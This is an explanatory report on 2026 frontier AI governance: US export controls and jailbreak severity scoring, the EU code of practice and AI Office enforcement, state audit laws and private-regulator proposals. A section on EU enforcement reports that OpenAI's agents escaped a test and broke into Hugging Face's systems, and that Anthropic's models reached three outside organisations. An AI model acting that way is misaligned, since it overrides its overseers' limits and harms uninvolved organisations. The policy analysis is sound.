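- **Early access.** Government testers will get models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work with them.
- **Information sharing.** Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
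- **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for government testing and research.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

Some of this restates what Anthropic was already doing with CAISI, but Lutnick's letter lifting the controls set its own conditions, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. If it broke these promises, the department could reimpose the restrictions, which makes the promises harder to abandon than the White House pledges.

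### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Much of the dispute was about whether one jailbreak was serious, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic therefore began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The draft has levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), and uses four criteria:

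| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | Weaker, widely available models can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it helps with | A narrow target | Many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn it into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
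| Discoverability | How easily someone can obtain it | It requires specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

On Anthropic's account, the finding in Amazon's report would score very low on capability gain. An official who thought it unlocked Mythos 5's full abilities would score it high. Using the scale would not have made them agree, but it would have identified a specific disagreement that testers could settle by giving other models the same tasks. Doing this on 12 June would have been much more useful than arguing over whether the jailbreak was "serious".

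One weakness is that capability gain depends on what else is available. As other models improve, the same jailbreak will get a lower score, even if a hospital it could be used to attack is no safer. Anthropic could fairly answer that withdrawing one model achieves little when an attacker can switch to another. But if every developer compares its model with the others, risk across the industry could rise without any jailbreak getting a high score.

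It also matters who does the scoring, because a developer has a reason to rate jailbreaks of its own models as minor, and its rivals may have a reason to rate them as severe. Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class. The scale is a draft by companies, so it cannot require the Commerce Department to act at one level or hold back at another.

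### OpenAI's limited release

By late June, the administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which the company had been showing to the government for about a month. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected such severe restrictions.

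OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found bugs and some building blocks of attacks in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI's protocol therefore did not require a halt. OpenAI still favoured a phased release because tests can't capture every way people might use a model, but the government wanted a narrower first phase than the company had planned.

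It is less clear who chose the 20 companies. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent officials a list. Axios reported that the government had approved them. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complaining about "the government picking the customers", which supports Axios's account.

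Both companies objected to case-by-case decisions. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. OpenAI said this kind of government control over access should not become "the long-term default", because it kept useful tools from the public and cyber defenders. OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process" under the June executive order instead. Predictable rules would help both companies commercially, and would also make it easier for outsiders to see whether officials treated rivals alike.

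### Who decides when cooperation fails

Anthropic decided to release Fable 5, and three days later the commerce secretary effectively reversed that decision with a letter. He then chose which organisations could use Mythos 5 and set the conditions for lifting the controls. When the voluntary arrangement broke down, the executive branch in practice made the final decisions, and it did so without a published standard.

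Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, argues that the United States now has a licensing regime for frontier models but does not want to admit it. This slightly overstates the case, since Anthropic's other models stayed on sale without a licence. But an administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. For the most capable models, that is very close to licensing, which the June order expressly does not authorise.

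Kessler gave Congress a similar message in July. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the order. This supports the lawyers who predicted that the voluntary review would be hard to refuse. Two weeks after the administration acted against Anthropic, OpenAI accepted a request it disliked, which also supports their prediction. But cooperating does not guarantee that a company will avoid similar action, since Anthropic had given the government a chance to test Fable 5's safeguards before releasing it.

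Export controls are also a poor substitute for a power to block releases. This directive cut off Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that checked every user's nationality could have complied and kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the model.

The directive's legality remains unsettled. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court to cancel the directive. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never ruled on whether the directive was legal. Anthropic complied and negotiated while preparing to sell shares to the public. Another developer in its position would probably do the same, because even a strong legal case could take months to win,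 and ignoring the order in the meantime would risk criminal penalties.

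## The European Union's code of practice

The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 under export rules written mainly for other technologies, whereas the European Union has a law made for models like Fable 5. The AI Act of 2024 puts duties on developers of general-purpose AI, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to carry out these duties, which the Act covers in little detail. Independent experts drafted the code with input from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

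### Duties in the Act, methods in the code

Article 53 of the Act covers every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, with some exceptions for open-source models. The developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 55, developers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, must also test the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with these duties.

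The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Running at full speed, 10,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ of these a second would reach the threshold in less than 12 days. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the threshold covered every frontier model at the time.

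Article 55 leaves open how much risk is too much and who should do the testing. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to answer such questions, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the present code as a bridge until European technical standards exist. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55 instead of devising its own proof. However, the safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Developers have the same legal duties whether or not they sign.

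Schuett and colleagues would have left most of this detail to the companies, whereas the EU asked outsiders to write it.

### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The participants included developers, small companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society organisations.

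Three working groups handled safety and security. Matthias Samwald, who researches AI in medicine, chaired the group on assessing risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance inside companies. Each group had two vice-chairs. One vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, which warned about industry influence on rules. A fourth group dealt with transparency and copyright.

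The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice* (2025). The final text was due that May but came out two months late. Participants commented through surveys and working-group meetings, and the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also mentions workshops for developers, which the Act calls providers.

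In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, criticized these workshops. They alleged that model developers had privileged access to the drafters while other participants had far fewer chances to be heard. In its own account of the process, the Commission emphasizes the number and variety of participants, but that doesn't show how much influence each of them had on the drafters.

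Article 56 of the Act treats developers differently from other groups. The AI Office may invite all developers of general-purpose models to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Some separate discussion with developers was probably also unavoidable, since only they can explain, for example, how long a full round of tests takes. The more important question is whether the developers got a weaker text.

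The third draft of the code required developers to obtain an independent external assessment before release unless they could show that the model was sufficiently safe. There was then talk of dropping the requirement, but the final code kept it mandatory, according to *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The final version applies to each systemic risk the developer has identified, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already been through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

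Although developers had access to the drafters, the code kept this provision, which takes up developers' time and opens their models to outsiders. It is only one provision, and its second exception could apply widely if qualified evaluators stay scarce. The code's chairs call the safety chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They are not neutral judges, but the alternatives at the time were mostly the companies' own protocols, which Stelling and colleagues had given such low scores.

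### From a risk scenario to a release

Once a developer knows that a model will pass the compute threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must finalize a safety and security framework, the code's name for a safety protocol, within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before the model's release. It then has five business days to send the AI Office an unredacted copy. The AI Office could therefore receive a new framework as little as about a week before the release.

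The framework must include an estimate of when the developer will have a model more dangerous than any it has built so far. It must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead. The code doesn't require them to have any influence.

For the model itself, the developer starts by identifying systemic risks. Four are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
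- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The developer must also look for other risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. It writes scenarios for each risk. For example, a person with a year of laboratory training might use the model to culture a dangerous virus.

The developer then sets acceptance levels. It defines tiers of risk based on what the model can do, in terms outsiders could measure, and decides in advance which tiers are acceptable and what safeguards each would require. It also has to justify these choices. In the biology example, one tier might begin where the model can correct a novice's laboratory mistakes as well as an expert could.

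The developer then reviews existing evidence, such as past incidents and what other models on the market can do. It tests its own model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Independent evaluators run their own tests. The developer compares the results with its acceptance levels. If the biological risk is too high, it adds safeguards, perhaps by filtering the training data or restricting access, and repeats the assessment from the beginning.

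Developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but the code requires them to set the levels in advance. They can later update their frameworks if they give each update a version number, a date and an explanation, and the regulator, the AI Office, receives it within five business days. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that setting the levels in advance prevents developers from loosening them just before a release. This is slightly too optimistic, because a company can still revise its European framework at that stage if it explains the change. OpenAI was still rewriting its Preparedness Framework weeks before it released Astra.

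The code also makes it harder for a company to obscure who was responsible. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories must assign and document responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring systemic risks at every level of the organisation. They still decide for themselves whether to release a model, but they must base that decision on whether the risks are acceptable. By the time of release, they give the AI Office a report on the model, its risk assessment and its safeguards, but they don't wait for a reply before releasing it.

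After release, the developer monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Serious incident | First report to the AI Office, after the developer learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
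| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A first report can be short, with updates to follow. The code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to report. But the deadlines have a weakness because they run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a developer with poor monitoring may learn late or never. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November 2026 that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

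### Who signed

When the European Commission published the list of signatories, Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are not known for frontier models, so the safety chapter has little relevance to them. It therefore matters more which leading developers are missing from the list than how many companies are on it.

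Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. Lawyers can argue about particular measures, but Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its code of practice for general purpose AI* quotes the code as stating that it only helps developers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". Meta's worry makes more sense as a prediction, because if the AI Office came to treat the code as the normal way to comply, a company that had read the Act more narrowly could struggle to defend its reading.

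xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright rules overreach. It must therefore prove in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. No major Chinese developer is on the list, though the Act also applies to Chinese models offered in Europe.

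Signing is voluntary, but it has benefits besides reducing paperwork. Wilson Sonsini's *EU releases final code of practice for general purpose AI models* (2025) warns that companies that don't sign may face closer scrutiny. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories can expect smaller fines, and reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation is overstated, since Meta refused to sign and kept selling in Europe. The American review of June 2026 may be just as hard to refuse, but developers can at least read the European terms before agreeing to them.

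Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently. The companies therefore still have a role in interpreting the rules after drafting ends. This may help settle technical questions quickly, but it also creates a regular channel between the regulator and the firms it regulates, which Meta and other critics might object to.

### What the AI Office can do

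The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them. Models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. For newer ones, the Commission now has four main powers:

| Article | Power | In the biology example |
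|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Ask for the results of the virus tests |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | Have experts repeat the tests |
| 93 | Require measures, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | Order stronger safeguards, or take the model off the European market |
| 101 | Fine the developer | Impose a penalty if the developer neglected the risk |

The Commission doesn't have to use all four in turn, but it will normally begin by asking questions. Restricting a model would have much the same effect as the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5, but the European power comes from a law about AI, with published duties that the Commission can accuse a developer of breaching. Developers don't need a licence to release a model, and the Commission can use the power when something has gone wrong or looks likely to.

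The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If T is the turnover, the maximum is:

max(0.03 × T, €15 million)

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million, or about 11 days' sales. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies instead, so a start-up with sales of €50 million could in theory lose 30% of them. Basing the percentage on the previous year's turnover also helps companies that are growing fast. If the first developer's sales tripled to €60 billion in the year of the fine, €600 million would be 1% of them.

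These are maximums, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He told Help Net Security (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026) that an order to stop using a system until its maker proves compliance could hurt more than a fine. That seems right for a frontier developer, whose customers can move to a rival within days, as some of Anthropic's did in June.

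To use these powers well, the AI Office needs to find out what happens inside companies. Employees and contractors can report breaches through an anonymous channel. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain about the model's developer under Article 89(2). Members of the public have a complaints tool, but it excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55, so a customer can't use it to report a developer they think has skipped its safety tests. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

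### The first questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in dealings with the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that must be wrong because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

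The AI Office sent one set of questions to the developers of the most advanced models, asking how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. A second set covered copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later said about ten companies received the safety questions and about twenty received the others, some of them Chinese. Euractiv had reported that more than thirty received the second set.

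Along with the safety questions, the AI Office sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work. The guidance matters because the code says only in general terms who counts as a qualified evaluator and how much access is enough. Experts and companies wrote the first version of the rule, and the regulator is now adding detail, roughly as Schuett and colleagues hoped.

If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it. By November every company had replied, Virkkunen told reporters, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. These replies are self-reported, and the AI Office can punish false answers but does not yet have the capacity to verify them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament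 and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter asks EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, for instance about computing power and test results, and calls for the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

Two incidents that summer gave the AI Office its first hard case. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations during tests of their own. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that both developers voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November it then asked both companies how many incidents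 there had been, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since.

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover these incidents, which happened during testing. But Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use, and that duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions." The drafters presumably had planned trials in mind, but the phrase arguably also covers an agent inside another company's servers.

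The safety chapter takes the broader view, since its signatories recognise that they should assess risks during development, both before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. A voluntary code can't extend the law, so this doesn't decide what the Act means, but it would be awkward for either company to argue that risks during testing were outside the AI Office's remit.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The same people said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

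Formal proceedings could also cause a dispute with the US government, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If the Commission goes ahead and the companies contest the case, the EU's courts may have to decide how broadly the exemption applies. A broad reading would leave the AI Office with strong powers over models on sale but much weaker powers before release, when both incidents took place.

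## State laws and outside auditors in California, Illinois and New York

The European code of practice normally requires outside evaluators before a release. In the United States, where Congress has passed no law on frontier models, California, New York and Illinois have written the binding rules. Of the three, only Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor, starting in 2028. California passed two laws in September 2026 about who may do such work, but the state doesn't require frontier developers to pay for it.

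### Three laws for developers and two for auditors

California set the pattern for state laws in September 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. In announcing the law, the Governor of California (2025) also mentioned a channel for reporting incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protection for whistleblowers, and a civil penalty that the attorney general can enforce.

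New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text close to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and added an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

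Illinois followed in early July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law is generally similar to the other two but is the only one of the three that requires an independent audit.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
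| SB 53, California | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report on each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same | Much the same, under a new state office | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
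| SB 315, Illinois | Much the same | Much the same, plus an annual independent audit | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| SB 813, California | Auditors that want a state designation | Show expertise and independence; report yearly on methods and funding | None | Loss of the designation | 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
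| AB 1405, California | Anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with state law | Register with the state; follow rules on independence | None | Removal from the register, and referral to the attorney general | 1 January 2029 |

The first three laws leave the most important choices to the company. Illinois, for example, requires a large developer to describe how it sets its risk thresholds but doesn't set any itself. Unlike a voluntary protocol, the law imposes a fine on a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A developer may still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic could therefore still have dropped its pledge to pause, but a company that left such a pledge in its framework and ignored it could be taken to court.

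This gives developers a reason to promise little. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to breach than a promise to run three named tests. Stelling and colleagues had already found many of the existing frameworks too vague to check. The laws partly counter this by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a vague statement isn't necessarily misleading.

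The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes and $3 million about every 80 minutes. The European maximum for the same developer would be 200 times the larger fine. The bad publicity from a state attorney general's lawsuit may deter a developer more than the fine.

The laws also define reportable incidents narrowly. In Illinois, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The European code requires companies to report such a theft within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt. This makes more sense because it allows a response before somebody uses the stolen weights.

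### What an Illinois auditor would do

Suppose a large developer hires an audit firm in March 2028. The firm must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the firm but can't make the fee depend on the findings.

The developer must then show the auditors whatever they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. It may require them to work on its premises and forbid them to take away notes or copies. These restrictions protect trade secrets but could make it hard for the auditors to defend a critical finding that the developer disputes.

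The auditors report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements and explain any material deviations. They also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

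The attorney general could sue if the auditors found that the developer had skipped a test its framework requires, but a developer that ran a weak test exactly as its framework describes could get a clean report. The outside assessments in the White House accord have the same problem. The Illinois audit is still stronger than the accord's because it is mandatory, the public sees part of the report, and the law sets some conditions for the auditors' independence.

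State officials may see no more of the report than the public does, because the developer can redact trade secrets and other sensitive details even when officials ask for access. Another clause exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. But the audit provisions don't require the developer to provide one.

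It is also unclear whether enough firms can do the work. Daniel Didech, who carried the bill in the Illinois House, spoke of a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms and large accounting firms, Rewind 93.5 reports. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes an earlier letter opposing AB 1405, in which California business groups called the same ecosystem "virtually non-existent." Both sides had an interest in their answer. Large accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, which is most of what the Illinois law requires. Far fewer firms could judge whether a test for biological risk was any good. Unlike the European code, the Illinois law has no exception for a developer that can't find a qualified firm.

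### Licensed private checkers

Illinois sets conditions for auditors but doesn't license them. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further and proposes licensing private regulators. The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and private regulators would apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve it. Every company in the industry would have to hire a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would write the detailed rules and check that companies comply, while the government would monitor the results and withdraw licences from regulators that fell short.

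The scheme responds to a weakness of governments. CAISI can't match the salaries that companies pay AI experts, but a private regulator that charged developers for its work might. Competition would also reward a regulator for finding a cheaper or more accurate test, whereas a government agency can keep using a poor one for years.

But competition may reward leniency instead, because a company that chooses and pays its regulator will prefer one that finds little wrong. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat that a regulator could lose its licence. The threat works if the government can tell good regulators from bad ones. It can do so for driverless cars, because accidents are common enough to count.

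A few years without a catastrophe from a frontier model would reveal little about a regulator's quality. Suppose a good regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and a bad regulator's clients have a 5% chance. The good regulator would have about a 95% chance (0.99⁵) of going five years without a disaster, and the bad one about a 77% chance (0.95⁵). An official who initially thought a regulator was equally likely to be good or bad should, after five years without a disaster, raise the probability that it was good only from 50% to 55%. The government would therefore have to judge regulators' methods as well as their results, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to spare it.

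Changing who pays auditors could reduce their temptation to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Rechecking would be harder in AI because measuring smoke is far easier than judging a frontier model, but random assignment and pooled pay would work in much the same way.

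None of the American laws has adopted this. The table compares the scheme with three laws or drafts, including the Great American AI Act, the congressional draft that would also put CAISI into law.

| Scheme | Who approves the checker | Who pays | Must a developer use one? | What a developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Government, by licence | Developer | Yes | A choice of regulator, and rules that can change quickly |
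| SB 315, Illinois | Nobody | Developer | Yes, every year | Compliance with the law |
| SB 813, California | State agency, by designation | Developer, at market rates | No | Evidence that a court may consider |
| Great American AI Act, draft | CAISI, by licence | Developer | Yes, twice a year | Compliance with the law |

The federal draft comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's idea. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the licensed bodies would assess whether a developer's framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it, and they would get unredacted records. CAISI could suspend their licences and refer their findings to the attorney general. A developer couldn't refuse a licensed auditor access to a model, though it might still be able to refuse CAISI.

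### How SB 813 changed

California came close to offering developers a much larger reward for using private checkers. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

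A shield like this gives a company a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the most lenient certifier. Anyone the model harmed would bear the losses from a careless certificate.

Legislators removed the presumption and replaced the attorney general with a new state commission. By the summer of 2026, the commission had seven seats and was to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for developers that wanted to show they exceeded it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for fields from healthcare to cybersecurity. The objection to the commission's size was fair, but legislators could have met it by adding staff. They dropped the commission instead.

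Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September. The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The text does not create a commission, although Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* says it does.

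The law expressly does not require a developer to hire one of these organizations. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the developer can present it in court but gets no presumption in its favour. Each designated organization reports to the state once a year on its methods and funding but doesn't have to report what it found in any model.

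In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework" and a sign that California is leading on assessing AI risks. The first description is more accurate. The law could still matter later because it would give another legislature that wanted to require audits a list of organizations to choose from.

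AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, has stricter rules on auditors' conduct. It bars auditors from evaluating systems or controls they materially helped to design (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), which addresses one of Desai's worries about the White House accord. Auditors must also state what they didn't assess and where the evidence had gaps. From 2029, a year after the first Illinois audits, anyone selling a covered audit must be registered. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules if they follow their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board handles complaints against them.

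Earlier versions of the law would have barred an auditor from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law is weaker and only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. A few developers pay the highest salaries in the field, so an auditor who hopes to join one of them has a reason to be lenient.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

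In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI regulation should be modeled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with mandatory tests and audits and the power to block a release. The FAA is also the usual example of what can go wrong when a regulator lets others do its checking. It had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing before two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

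Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. Under the delegation system, Boeing employees approved parts of the design on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess how Boeing proposed to certify it. The House transportation committee said in its final report, in September 2020, that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In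 a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived potential "undue pressure". In 2021, Boeing admitted in a criminal settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

The official findings differ. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was basically sound and that the FAA should improve it, not abandon it. The crashes show how delegation can fail when the checkers work for the company and the regulator no longer understands what they are checking. They don't prove that it always fails, because aviation became very safe while manufacturers did much of the certifying.

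Supporters of licensed private checkers can fairly reply that their scheme avoids the first problem, because the checker would be a separate company. Illinois bans financial interests between a checker and the company it checks, and California bans auditors from reviewing their own work. A licensed body can also lose its licence, and unlike an engineer at Boeing, who had only one employer, it has other clients if one leaves.

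That last safeguard would be weak in AI, where five or six developers could provide nearly all of a specialist auditor's income. Separation isn't a guarantee in any case, since Arthur Andersen was a separate company from Enron and still approved its false accounts until Enron collapsed in 2001.

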